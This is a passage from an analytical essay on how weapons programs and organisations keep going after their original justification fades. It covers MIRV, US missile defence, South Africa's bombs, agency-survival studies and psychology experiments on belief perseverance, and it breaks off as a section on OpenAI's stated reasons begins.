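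The Soviets did eventually build the missiles, and the American build-up may have been one of their reasons. By mid-1973 they had 1,550 ICBM launchers to America's 1,054, according to the Department of Defense. In the case of the missile gap, then, the new threat used to justify the program later became real.

### MIRV after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Air Force wanted more than 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara kept the number at 1,000 partly by putting more warheads on each one. A missile with MIRV carries a small manoeuvring stage, called a bus, that changes course slightly before releasing each warhead, so that each falls towards a different target. American engineers had already used similar stages to put several satellites into orbit from one rocket. The government authorised MIRV for the Minuteman in 1965, and the three-warhead Minuteman III entered service in 1970.

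The best-known reason for MIRV, which put several warheads on one missile, was Soviet missile defence. The Soviets were installing interceptors around Moscow, a system the Americans called Galosh. An attacker can exhaust such a defence by sending more warheads than it has interceptors. In 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that MIRV was a "hedge". He said the United States could negotiate over MIRV if the Soviets turned out not to be protecting their cities.

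In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each of them two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece. In 1974 they reduced this to one site. The effect on the case for MIRV is easy to calculate. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles. Even if each had carried a single warhead, and every Soviet interceptor at two complete sites had worked perfectly, the defence could have stopped

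200 / (1,054 + 656) = 11.7 percent

of them. The Soviets had actually built 64 launchers. A statement in the Congressional Record had drawn the conclusion in 1971, before the treaty. If the talks succeeded in limiting missile defences, the United States would never have needed Poseidon, its submarine missile with MIRV, and could have saved about $4 billion.

James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, agreed with this reasoning when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 4 March 1974. Senator Stuart Symington asked why the United States needed MIRV if the Soviets did not deploy missile defences. Schlesinger answered that it did not, and added, "We would not deploy it in the absence of ABM" (Krepon, *Why MIRV?*). He said research should continue in case the Soviets broke the treaty. The Congressional Record had announced a closed session, so he was probably not saying this for the public's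 benefit.

But the United States had been deploying MIRV for nearly four years and did not stop. In his annual report, dated the same day, Schlesinger asked for $285 million to buy 61 more Minuteman IIIs. He wanted to keep the production line going at the lowest feasible rate, five missiles a month, so that the government could later choose to deploy more than the planned 550. In the report, he justified this by President Nixon's wish for "other strategic options" rather than by Soviet defences. These options were limited nuclear strikes on military targets in place of the mass destruction of cities. According to the report, the American force would grow from 6,784 weapons to 7,940 between mid-1973 and mid-1974 without any additional launchers or bombers.

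MIRV always had a second purpose, which counts against reading it as the clear case of rationale substitution that Schlesinger's testimony alone suggests. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes a written answer in which Foster told the Senate in 1968 that the idea had originated as a way to hit more targets. Planners in 1961 and 1962 had identified more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and only later noticed that MIRV could also overwhelm a defence. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first secretary of defense, said in 1969 that Congress had been funding MIRV research before anyone knew about Galosh.

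Ruchonnet (1976) came to a similar conclusion in *MIRV*, a classified history for the Livermore weapons laboratory. He began by asking Symington's question about the Soviets, who were installing MIRV although neither the United States nor China had extensive defences. He argued that the American program had "two entirely independent reasons", the need to penetrate defences and a growing list of targets. A history written for a weapons laboratory was likely to find the program justified, but its readers had security clearances and did not need a public excuse.

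The design supports him. To exhaust a defence, a missile only has to scatter several warheads over one target, and the Polaris submarine missile already did that. Aiming each warhead separately is more difficult, and its main advantage is in hitting separate targets. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, made this point to the Senate in 1969. More warheads also helped against missile silos. *The Origin of MIRV* cites calculations in which an accurate 50-kiloton warhead has a 62 percent chance of destroying a hardened target, and three such warheads have a chance of

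1 − (1 − 0.62)³ = 0.945

or about 95 percent.

The second purpose became more pressing after the first one faded. Krepon notes in a later essay, *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), that Soviet factories were turning out 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the treaty talks. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in 1972 that MIRV was "developed at first as a hedge against ABM", but in his memoirs he called it a counterweight to the Soviet missile numbers. Krepon thinks MIRV's advocates offered many reasons to see which would work best, and that the strongest were the Soviet build-up and the wish to target Soviet forces.

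So the reason for keeping MIRV was about ten years older than the treaty, and McNamara had stated it publicly in 1967. The government kept MIRV without making a fresh decision. The physicist Richard Garwin, quoted in *The Origin of MIRV*, recalled that when the threat of Soviet defences disappeared in 1972, "We did not really consider giving them up." Foster's condition for negotiating had more or less been met, but nobody acted on it.

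Herbert York thought that no official could have stopped MIRV, because several lines of research led to it and any one of several arguments for it would have been enough. *The Origin of MIRV* disputes his point about the research. Soviet engineers released a second vehicle from an orbiting spacecraft in the early 1960s, on their first missions to Venus, but the Soviet Union did not deploy MIRV until the mid-1970s, so a government can have the technology for years without building the weapon. York's point about the arguments is harder to dismiss, since it describes what happened in 1972.

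### The changing purposes of American missile defence

The United States has been trying to build its own missile defences since the 1940s, and their official purpose has changed more often than that of any other program described here. McNamara opposed a large system because he thought the Soviets could defeat it more cheaply by adding missiles. Under pressure from Congress, he announced a small one in his 1967 San Francisco speech, called Sentinel, which would protect cities from China. CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense* describes this choice as a way to limit pressure for a bigger system.

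China did not have an ICBM in 1967. Seven years later, Schlesinger's annual report still described the Chinese missile as under test and expected it before the end of the decade. Sentinel was not absurd, because a defence has to be ready before the missiles are. But McNamara seems to have been concerned mainly with Congress, so China looks more like a pretext than a motive.

In 1969 Nixon turned Sentinel into Safeguard, which used much of the same equipment to protect American missile silos from the real and growing threat of a Soviet attack. Its only site, in North Dakota, began operating in 1975, but by then the ABM Treaty limited it to 100 interceptors. Congress voted to close it, and the Army shut it down in February 1976, after 315 days.

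Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983, hoping to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". In the first phase, its planners aimed only to stop 40 percent of the first wave of a Soviet attack, which would leave Soviet commanders unsure that they could destroy the American missile force. The plans included 1,000 interceptors on the ground and at least as many in orbit.

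The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the best test in this history, because it removed the main threat behind a program as large as SDI. Henry Cooper, who soon became SDI's director, had already proposed in 1990 redirecting it against attacks of up to 200 warheads, such as a rogue submarine might launch. President George H. W. Bush adopted the idea in January 1991 and extended it to missiles from any source. After Iraq fired dozens of short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War, Congress called for a first site by 1996. The Clinton administration then cancelled the orbiting interceptors and cut the budget for defending the American homeland by more than half.

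The program had shrunk along with the threat until 1995, when the new Republican majority in Congress tried to require a defence of all fifty states by 2003. The intelligence agencies had just concluded that for the next 15 years no country beyond the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Clinton vetoed the bill, partly because of that estimate. Congress rejected the estimate and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, which reported in 1998 that the danger was closer. A few weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a limited defence as soon as the technology allowed.

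The 1995 estimate was correct on its own terms, because North Korea first tested a missile with that kind of range in 2017. But the system took many years to build, and the threat did arrive. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Defending the Homeland* (2020), which Congress had requested, found that North Korea had achieved an intercontinental capability, that Iran had not, and that long-range missiles had not spread as widely as expected in the late 1990s. By then the United States had 44 interceptors, far fewer than were planned under SDI. North Korea was therefore a speculative reason for a small defence when Congress first tried to require one, but a good reason from some point in the 2010s.

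The equipment also did more than the stated purpose required. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) calls this "technology creep". American officials insisted until 2022 that they were defending only against rogue states and would deter Russia and China with nuclear weapons. Meanwhile the Navy installed radars almost 100 times as sensitive as the old ones, and the Pentagon considered using ship-based interceptors, designed for regional defence, to protect the homeland. Russian and Chinese planners had to allow for the possibility that this was a hidden plan, though Sankaran doesn't claim that it was.

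President Trump dropped the distinction in January 2025, when he ordered a shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" (quoted in The War Zone's *Weaponizing Space Key To Trump’s Iron Dome Missile Defense Shield Vision*). In the order, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), he called missile attack the most catastrophic threat facing the country and said Reagan's program had ended before it reached its goal. The project is now called Golden Dome.

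Russia and China have more missiles than North Korea, but it is unclear whether Golden Dome will be able to stop them. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said it was giving priority to attacks by rogue states and to "decapitation", a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) contrasts these priorities with Trump's order. It also compares Guetlein's figure of $185 billion over ten years with the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would carry out the order in full.

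By November 2026, the Golden Dome program office had committed all of the nearly $25 billion that Congress provided in 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the Pentagon aims to have a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and to finish in 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. Funding for the coming year is uncertain. Senate appropriators support the project but have criticised the Pentagon for relying on one-time funds, and they want an independent cost estimate.

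### Programs that ended or shrank

The United States began working on biological weapons during the Second World War because it feared that Germany and Japan would use them. After both were defeated, the Soviet Union became the program's new justification, as it had for the atomic bomb. In the 1950s the Army built a factory in Arkansas to produce biological agents. On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the stockpile.

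The Soviet threat had not gone away, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program after signing a 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Nixon's government had reviewed the subject earlier in 1969 and found that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that the United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Continuing was also risky, because poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In terms of the simple rule, the weapons added very little benefit beyond that of the nuclear arsenal, while h was considerable. In 1971 Nixon gave part of Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, a new purpose as a site for cancer research.

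South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six bombs and had started on a seventh. Its scientists began in the early 1970s with nuclear explosives for mining and construction. Accounts differ on when the government decided to make weapons. The government justified them by citing Soviet influence in southern Africa, and above all the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola in 1975. It hoped that revealing the bombs in a crisis would force Western countries to come to its aid.

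In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola, and South Africa agreed to the independence of neighbouring Namibia. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. Early in 1990 he ordered the bombs dismantled. South Africa had finished the work by the middle of 1991, when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons. De Klerk told parliament about the program only in March 1993, when he explained that the threat had disappeared and the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations.

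Many observers suspect that de Klerk's government also didn't want to leave a nuclear arsenal to the African National Congress, with which he was about to negotiate. His explanation may be incomplete, as the reasons governments give for continuing a program can be, but it fits the dates well, and both reasons could be true.

The end of the Cold War also led to large cuts in American weapons programs. The Air Force had planned to buy 132 B-2s, stealth bombers designed to carry nuclear weapons through Soviet air defences. Richard Cheney, the secretary of defense, reduced the number to 75 in April 1990, and in January 1992 Bush stopped production at 20. Bush also cancelled Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile that was to be carried on blast-resistant trucks so that a Soviet first strike could not easily destroy it. The missile had made its first successful flight only the previous April.

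The B-2's supporters then found a new reason to build it. In 1995 seven former secretaries of defense, including Schlesinger and Cheney himself, urged the government to keep producing the bomber for wars with conventional weapons. That role kept the existing bombers useful, and they first saw combat over Serbia in 1999. Full production did not restart, although the Air Force converted a test aircraft into a twenty-first bomber.

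The United States also moved away from MIRV, though not steadily. In 1983 Kissinger called for eliminating multiple warheads because a missile that carries several is a tempting target for a first strike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010), the United States limited its force of ten-warhead Peacekeeper missiles to 50 and withdrew the last of them in 2005. In 2010 it planned to leave a single warhead on each Minuteman. *To MIRV or Not to MIRV* reports that in 2003 and 2004, after the treaty requiring single warheads had lapsed, the Pentagon considered keeping multiple warheads.

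### What the stopped programs had in common

No obvious explanation covers every case. Midgetman may have been easier to cancel because it was unfinished and most of the spending still lay ahead. But South Africa gave up completed bombs, the United States gave up biological weapons that the Army had in storage, and Congress closed Safeguard when it was already operating. It may matter more whether the armed forces rely on a weapon from day to day. By 1972 MIRV was part of American war plans, whereas South Africa kept its bombs locked in vaults and American commanders saw little use for biological weapons.

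The remaining cost best explains why the B-2 program was cut short. Stopping at 20 saved the price of 55 bombers, and Bush could do it without giving up any that the Air Force already had. Cost explains much less about why South Africa's nuclear program and the biological weapons program ended, since both were cheap by comparison. For MIRV, cost was a reason to continue, because adding warheads was a cheaper way to cover more targets than adding missiles, and Laird believed Congress would not pay for more missiles.

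New leaders made two of the clearest decisions to stop. Nixon had been president for ten months when he renounced biological weapons, and de Klerk for about five when he gave up the bomb. Neither had to admit that a program he had started was no longer needed. But Nixon was just as new in 1969 when he went ahead with MIRV, and Kennedy was new when he enlarged the missile force, so a change of leader only provides an opportunity to stop. For biological weapons, Nixon also had a review in which stopping was a real option and a substitute that he already trusted.

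It also mattered who would lose if a program ended. Very few South Africans knew about the bombs, so no voters or members of parliament could defend them. The biological program belonged to only one part of the Army. Missile defence had large contractors and strong support in Congress, where Republicans wanted to build it even when the intelligence agencies saw no new threat. Organisation theorists have tried to explain why such supporters are so good at finding new purposes for a program. Supporters don't always get what they want, and the B-2's didn't, but they can usually save part of the program.

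| Program | Original threat | When it was known to have faded | What happened | New reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ICBM build-up | A Soviet lead in missiles | September 1961 | Grew to 1,000 Minutemen | Possible Soviet growth |
| MIRV | Soviet missile defences | May 1972 | Deployment went on | More targets and growing Soviet forces, both cited before 1972 |
| American missile defence | Soviet missiles | 1991 | Shrank, then grew | Accidents and rogue states, then Russia and China as well |
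| American biological weapons | Germany and Japan | 1945 | Went on until 1969 | The Soviet Union |
| South African bombs | Soviet and Cuban forces in the region | 1988 to 1989 | Dismantled by 1991 | None |
| B-2 bomber | The Soviet Union | 1989 to 1991 | 21 built out of 132 planned | Conventional bombing |
| Midgetman | A Soviet first strike | 1991 | Cancelled in 1992 | None |

### Why the table gives no rate

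Five of the seven programs in the table continued for some time with another reason. It would be a mistake to conclude that this happens five times out of seven, because historians tend to neglect programs that ended early. Suppose that 100 programs lose their original threat, and that 20 continue while 80 stop. If historians study three-quarters of those that continue but only a tenth of those that stop, they will have 15 cases of the first kind and 8 of the second. The share that continued will appear to be

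15 / (15 + 8) = 65 percent

when it is really 20 percent. Nobody knows the true figures for weapons programs, so nobody can correct for the bias.

Adding programs that stopped, such as South Africa's, doesn't solve the problem. Those cases are also famous, because governments rarely destroy finished weapons, and a writer can change the proportion of programs that stopped by including more of them. The count also depends on where one program ends and the next begins. Missile defence can be counted as one program that survived for decades under changing names, or as several programs, of which Sentinel, Safeguard and SDI all ended.

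To estimate how often weapons programs outlive the threat that justified them, a researcher would have to choose the programs before knowing their outcomes. One way would be to list every weapon in the Pentagon's 1985 budget that officials justified by a particular Soviet capability. Most of the weapons listed would be unfamiliar, and the researcher would then find out what had happened to each by 1995.

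## Why new reasons appear: organisation studies and experiments

Nobody seems to have followed a complete list of weapons programs to see which ones outlived their threats. Political scientists have done something similar with government agencies, although they tracked whether the agencies survived rather than whether their purposes did. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman started with 175 agencies in the American executive departments in 1923. Fifty years later, 148 were still there, and many readers took his book as proof that agencies hardly ever die.

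Later writers have reported Kaufman's 27 deaths in three different ways. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, give the correct rate, 15 percent. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, compares the 27 with a total of 421 agencies, which would make the rate 6 percent. But 246 of those agencies were founded after 1923 and were counted only because they still existed in 1973, so none could have been among the deaths. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations*, gives a rate of 27 percent, apparently mistaking the number of deaths for a percentage. Glor and Lewis both point out that Kaufman's method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

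Lewis avoided this problem by following 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He reports that 251 of them, "or 62%", had ended by 1997. But 251 is 59 percent of 426, and Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) used a slightly smaller set from the same period in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, and 57 percent of those agencies had ended. The exact share is uncertain, but it is more than half.

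| Study | Agencies followed | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923, until 1973 | 27 | 15 percent |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | 251 | 59 percent |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 created from 1946 to 1997 | 227 | 57 percent |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created from 1933 to 1936, until 2007 | 47 | 75 percent |

Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 3.8 percent ended in an average year, compared with roughly 0.3 percent of Kaufman's. Age explains part of the difference. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency opens, and most of Kaufman's agencies had passed that point by 1923. The same pattern appears among the 63 New Deal agencies that Boin and colleagues studied, of which 19 lasted five years or less and 20 lasted at least fifty.

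Part of the remaining difference comes from how Kaufman and Lewis defined an agency's death. Kaufman counted a death only when the boundary around a group of staff had disappeared. Lewis also counted agencies that had changed their name, location and function, even if many of the same people stayed. By Lewis's rule, the Manhattan Engineer District probably died in 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission took over its factories, even though the factories kept making bomb material.

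An agency's work often continues after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a board in the Department of Transportation to take over the remaining duties. Glor reports a larger study by Peters and Hogwood of 2,245 changes in the federal bureaucracy from 1933 to 1982. Only 14 percent of the changes were outright terminations, while in 49 percent one organisation succeeded another. So although Lewis refutes the idea that agencies are immortal, governments may still seldom give up an activity once they have started it.

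Lewis found that agencies are at greater risk when their political opponents come to power, which fits the role of new leaders in ending the American biological weapons program and the South African bomb. But a party can also close agencies it created. Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress had closed 83 percent of the New Deal agencies that ended, all of them created by Democrats. A program can also survive after its purpose is obsolete. The government set up a helium reserve in the 1920s to supply its airships, and Congress did not act to close it until the 1990s.

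### A charity that outlived its disease

In goal succession, an organisation adopts a new purpose after its first one has been achieved or has lapsed. The best-known study of it, *The Volunteers* (1957) by the sociologist David Sills, describes the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Franklin Roosevelt, who had been diagnosed with polio, founded it in 1938 to fight the disease. Its volunteers collected small donations from millions of people. By 1954, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, the foundation was receiving nearly half of the money Americans gave to health charities.

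In April 1955 the foundation announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. It had funded his research, and now had to decide how to use the "energy and devotion" of its volunteers, as e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* puts it. Sills published his book before the foundation had decided, but he expected the foundation to find a new purpose, partly because many volunteers already saw it as more than a campaign against one disease. He compared it with older organisations such as the YMCA, which had changed its aims and prospered, and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had kept campaigning against alcohol and lost influence.

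The foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, first considered taking up mental health. Mary Lasker, who campaigned for medical research, recalled in an oral history held by Columbia University that he called it the greatest single problem facing Americans. She said it was "a great shame" that he did not pursue it. In 1958 he chose arthritis and birth defects instead. The organisation, now called the March of Dimes, still works on the health of mothers and babies.

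O'Connor evidently started with the foundation and looked for a cause that would keep it going. In a weapons program, that order would be a reason for suspicion. It matters much less here because a charity for sick children carries little of the danger represented by h in the decision rule, so even a fairly modest new benefit can justify continuing. The foundation also changed its purpose in public, and donors who disliked the new one could stop giving.

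There was also a good case for the change. The foundation already knew how to organise volunteers, raise money and pay for laboratory research, which another charity would have needed years to learn. PBS adds that even in 1954 polio was a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis, heart disease or cancer, so the money might do more good elsewhere. An organisation's existing skills are a legitimate reason to consider a new purpose, but they do not show that the purpose is worth its cost, and people who have such skills are likely to overrate the problems that call for them.

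The Federal Energy Administration, an American agency of the 1970s, is a more doubtful example. The government set up its forerunner in late 1973 to manage shortages caused by the Arab oil embargo, which lasted five months. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) describes how the temporary agency then adopted the broader aim of energy independence, to protect the country from future embargoes. Its administrator, Frank Zarb, toured the country warning that another embargo was likely. By 1976 the agency was responsible for car efficiency standards, appliance labels and a plan to store a billion barrels of oil underground, and its officials could point to these duties when Congress asked why it should continue. Congress had assigned the duties by law, but the agency's officials had asked for most of them.

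Washington Monthly was hostile to the agency but thought its staff sincerely believed in their work. The staff were also partly right, since a second oil crisis came in 1979, after the revolution in Iran, and later presidents drew on the oil reserve in several emergencies. Congress had given the agency only another 18 months, and in 1977 the new Department of Energy absorbed it. A table of closures would show an agency that lasted only about four years, yet nearly all its work continued.

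### Answers looking for questions

The polio foundation lost its purpose and then looked for another. In other organisations, some people already have a favourite project and are waiting for a problem it might solve. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) based a theory on this in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. Their theory concerns what they called organised anarchies, whose members have unclear and inconsistent aims, do not fully understand how their organisation works, and take part in its decisions only some of the time.

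In such places, they argued, four things come along separately: problems, solutions, participants, and occasions when someone has to decide something. A meeting about next year's budget is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. The outcome depends heavily on which problems, solutions and people happen to be there. A solution is "somebody's product", and its owner may have it long before anybody has the problem. A university department that has bought a computer, for example, will discover tasks that need one.

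"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" also describes a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten decisions and twenty problems, run over twenty time periods. Each person works on whichever available decision is closest to completion, and problems are attached to decisions by the same rule. A decision goes through once people have put in enough effort to cover all the problems attached to it. Because people and problems follow the same rule, they tend to move together, and many decisions go through only before any problems have arrived or after they have left. The simulated organisation therefore makes many decisions but solves relatively few problems.

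The simulation does not test the theory's most famous claim, that solutions look for problems. Cohen and colleagues replaced the matching of particular solutions to particular problems with a number that sets how much of people's effort is effective, so the simulation contains no individual solutions. The claim rests on their reading of seven studies of universities. They also wrote that the theory describes only a portion of what any organisation does.

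The garbage can model fits the wartime Manhattan Project poorly, because Groves had one clear goal and decided who took part. It fits the Super after 1945 better, since Teller had a weapon in mind for years and offered it as the answer to a series of different problems. It fits American missile defence best, because presidents and members of Congress came and went for decades while the technology remained a solution in need of a suitable enemy. The model's simulation may also help explain how the United States kept MIRV in 1972. If people can make a decision after its problem has gone, an official doesn't need to invent a new reason to continue, because nobody is asking for one.

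The political scientist James Kurth looked for the pressure to continue among the manufacturers. In work published from the early 1970s, he noticed that when a large aerospace production line was finishing one contract, the government tended to give it another for a similar product. He called this the follow-on imperative. Lockheed's factory in Georgia went from building one military transport aircraft, the C-141, to a bigger one, the C-5A. Kurth also described a "bail-out" imperative, by which the government gave contracts to companies in financial trouble. Officials who want to keep a factory open still have to give Congress a military reason for the next weapon, so on Kurth's account the need for an order comes before the threat used to justify it.

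The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States had only a few large production lines and was always buying something, so new contracts would often have followed old ones even if officials had thought only about the Soviet Union. Engineers who have just built a transport aircraft may also be the best people to build the next one. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) tested four kinds of explanation against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. He concluded that no single theory was enough, and that his own did not easily explain MIRV, for which strategic and bureaucratic explanations seemed more plausible.

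His theory better explains the Minuteman III, the missile that carried MIRV, because Schlesinger wanted more of them in 1974 largely to keep the production line open. The B-2 is evidence against the theory, because the government let production end without ordering a similar bomber to replace the lost work.

### Beliefs that survive their evidence

Theories about organisations explain who gains from a new reason for continuing a program, but not how honest people come to believe it. Psychologists have studied this question by giving volunteers a reason and then taking it away.

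Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard published the classic experiment in 1975. They showed students pairs of suicide notes, one real and one fake, and asked them to pick out the real ones. They told some students that they had been right 24 times out of 25, and others that they had been right only 10 times. The experimenter then admitted that he had fixed these scores in advance, regardless of the students' answers. Even so, students who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs. Explaining to students how such beliefs persist largely removed the effect on their view of themselves, which suggests that they had not been aware of the process.

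In 1980 Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross studied why people keep a belief after the evidence for it is discredited. They gave people two case studies of firefighters. In one version the risk-taking firefighter succeeded and the cautious one did not, and in the other version the outcomes were reversed. Some people also wrote an explanation of how risk-taking was connected to success or failure. Either connection is easy to explain, because a firefighter has to act boldly but also avoid getting killed. The researchers then revealed that they had made up both cases. People still kept much of the belief they had formed, and the results suggested that those who had explained it held it more firmly.

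An explanation written to account for the evidence can therefore support the belief after the evidence has gone. Officials write such explanations as part of their job, in memos, speeches and funding requests. But in these experiments the original belief survived, so belief perseverance better explains why people are slow to accept that a threat has gone than why a different one takes its place. If the same thing had happened in the Manhattan Project, officials would have continued to fear a German bomb after the Strasbourg papers, as some of them did, but they would not have started talking about Japan or the Soviet Union as a result.

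Later researchers have reproduced the effect but also found limits to it. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) found that it persisted when people learned only that their scores were false, but mostly disappeared when they also learned that the test itself was meaningless. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies, with 6,527 participants, on the related question of whether false information continues to influence people after someone corrects it. It did, but the average effect was very small, a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well when people had heard the false claim several times or when the correction came much later. Both conditions are common in a program that has lasted for years.

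### Commitments that survive their inducement

A car dealer who low-balls a customer offers a very good price, waits for the customer to decide to buy, and then finds a reason to raise the price. Many customers buy the car anyway. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tested this technique in 1978 by asking students to take part in a study that began at seven in the morning. Of the students who knew the start time before deciding, 31 percent agreed and 24 percent turned up. The others learned it only after saying yes, and could then change their minds. Of this group, 56 percent still agreed and 53 percent turned up. In a further experiment, the technique worked only if people had made their first decision freely.

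Michael Pallak and his colleagues reported a longer test in 1980, among Iowa households that heated their homes with gas. Advice on saving energy and a request to follow it had made no difference alone. The researchers then promised another group that local newspapers would publish their names as public-spirited citizens. These households used 12.2 percent less gas in the first month. They then received a letter saying that the newspapers would not print their names. Their savings rose to 15.5 percent for the rest of the winter. In a similar summer study of air conditioning, savings rose from 27.8 percent before the letter to 41.6 percent after it.

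Of these experiments, this one comes closest to rationale substitution. The households started saving energy for publicity and continued when it was no longer on offer. Cialdini's explanation is that they had meanwhile found their own reasons, such as lower bills, less dependence on foreign oil or pride in being careful with energy, and that losing the outside reward let them take full credit for their efforts. This is plausible, but gas readings don't show why people turned down the heating. Habit would also explain why the savings lasted, though not so easily why they grew.

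The reasons people found would also have been good ones. Lower bills were always worth having, and a household that noticed this only because of a newspaper's promise was not fooling itself when it carried on. If it had weighed the bills against the discomfort, its decision to carry on would have been a case of legitimate updating.

Burger and Caputo (2015) combined the later experiments on the low-ball effect and found it reliable. Its cause is less certain. Burger and Petty (1981) found that people were much less likely to accept the worse offer if a different person presented it, which suggests that they felt obliged to whoever had asked them first rather than attached to the task. No one seems to have directly replicated the Iowa study. Lokhorst and colleagues (2013) reviewed experiments in which people promised to save energy, recycle and so on, and concluded that such promises do change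 behaviour. The review supports the first half of the Iowa result but does not address the more surprising half, which concerns what happens when an inducement disappears.

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more money into a failing choice. It differs from finding new reasons for that choice, because people can escalate while giving the same reason throughout.

### Changing the standard to keep the choice

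In the third group of experiments, people kept a preferred choice by changing their minds about what mattered. Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley (2004) asked participants to choose a manager for a construction company. One leading candidate had more education and the other more experience. About three-quarters chose the better-educated candidate when that candidate was a man, or when they did not know either candidate's sex. When the better-educated candidate was a woman, fewer than half chose her, and participants gave education less weight in their reasons. In the series' experiments on college admissions, participants also changed how they weighed qualifications, this time in favour of black applicants.

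Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked participants to consider two candidates for police chief, one streetwise and the other with more formal education. The psychologists varied which candidate was a man and which was a woman. Participants judged the candidates' strengths accurately but decided that the job required whichever strengths the man had. When a second group had to commit to the criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

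These experiments are the most useful for explaining how justifications change, because the choice stays the same while the standard changes to fit it. A single participant's answer would not look biased, since a police chief may well need an education. The bias appears only when a researcher compares groups who saw the same credentials with the sexes swapped. Historians cannot make such a comparison, because they cannot rerun 1972 with a treaty that banned MIRV's other targets and left Soviet missile defences alone, to see whether officials would then have said that defences had been the main reason all along.

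It is harder to tell whether the participants knew they were favouring a man, since people who do so knowingly also have a motive to cite education. Uhlmann and Cohen found that those who felt most sure of their objectivity showed more bias, which is easier to explain if they were sincere.

Tierney and colleagues repeated the police chief study for *Creative destruction in science* (2020) and did not find the original preference for the man. Attitudes to women in such jobs may have changed in the fifteen years between the studies, or the first result may have been due to chance, as its samples were fairly small. Either way, the new study is a poor test of the shifting standard, because people who don't prefer the man have no need to adjust the criteria in his favour.

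### From one person to a government

All these experiments tested individuals, most of them students, who had little at stake. Apart from the energy study, the experiments usually lasted a day or so at most. They show that a person can lose a reason, keep the choice or belief it supported, and find another justification without noticing, but they cannot show that any government or company has done this.

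The experimental findings apply more readily to some people in these programs than to others. The physicists at Los Alamos had mostly volunteered, and the low-ball effect depends on a free choice. The excuses in Rotblat's list of his colleagues' reasons are also ones that individuals gave for their own decisions. Truman inherited the project, so he had made no commitment in 1942 that could have outlasted its reason. An organisation can also continue after replacing nearly everyone who made the original choice. The explanation must then lie in its contracts, its staff, its supporters in Congress or the merits of the work.

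Organisations also have protections that a student in a laboratory lacks. They keep records of their earlier reasons, which rivals, auditors and legislatures may want to read. But a large organisation employs many people to think of arguments, and only one of them has to find a reason the rest can believe. The experiments tested neither effect, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

Officials could adapt the remedy that worked for Uhlmann and Cohen by writing down, before starting a program, what discovery would end it. John Foster came close to this when he offered to negotiate over MIRV if Soviet cities turned out to be undefended. But the participants in the experiment had to apply their criteria almost immediately, whereas MIRV was already in service by the time Foster's condition was met.

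## OpenAI's stated reasons, 2015 to 2026

In 2018 OpenAI stated in advance what would make it stop, roughly as John Foster had done for MIRV. The company was more than two years old by then, and its founders had already discussed in private why it should exist. Many of their emails became public after one of them, Elon Musk, sued, so we can compare what the founders told each other with what they told the public and what they put in legally required documents. The emails are not a neutral sample, since OpenAI published some of them itself to discredit Musk's case.

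### Someone other than Google

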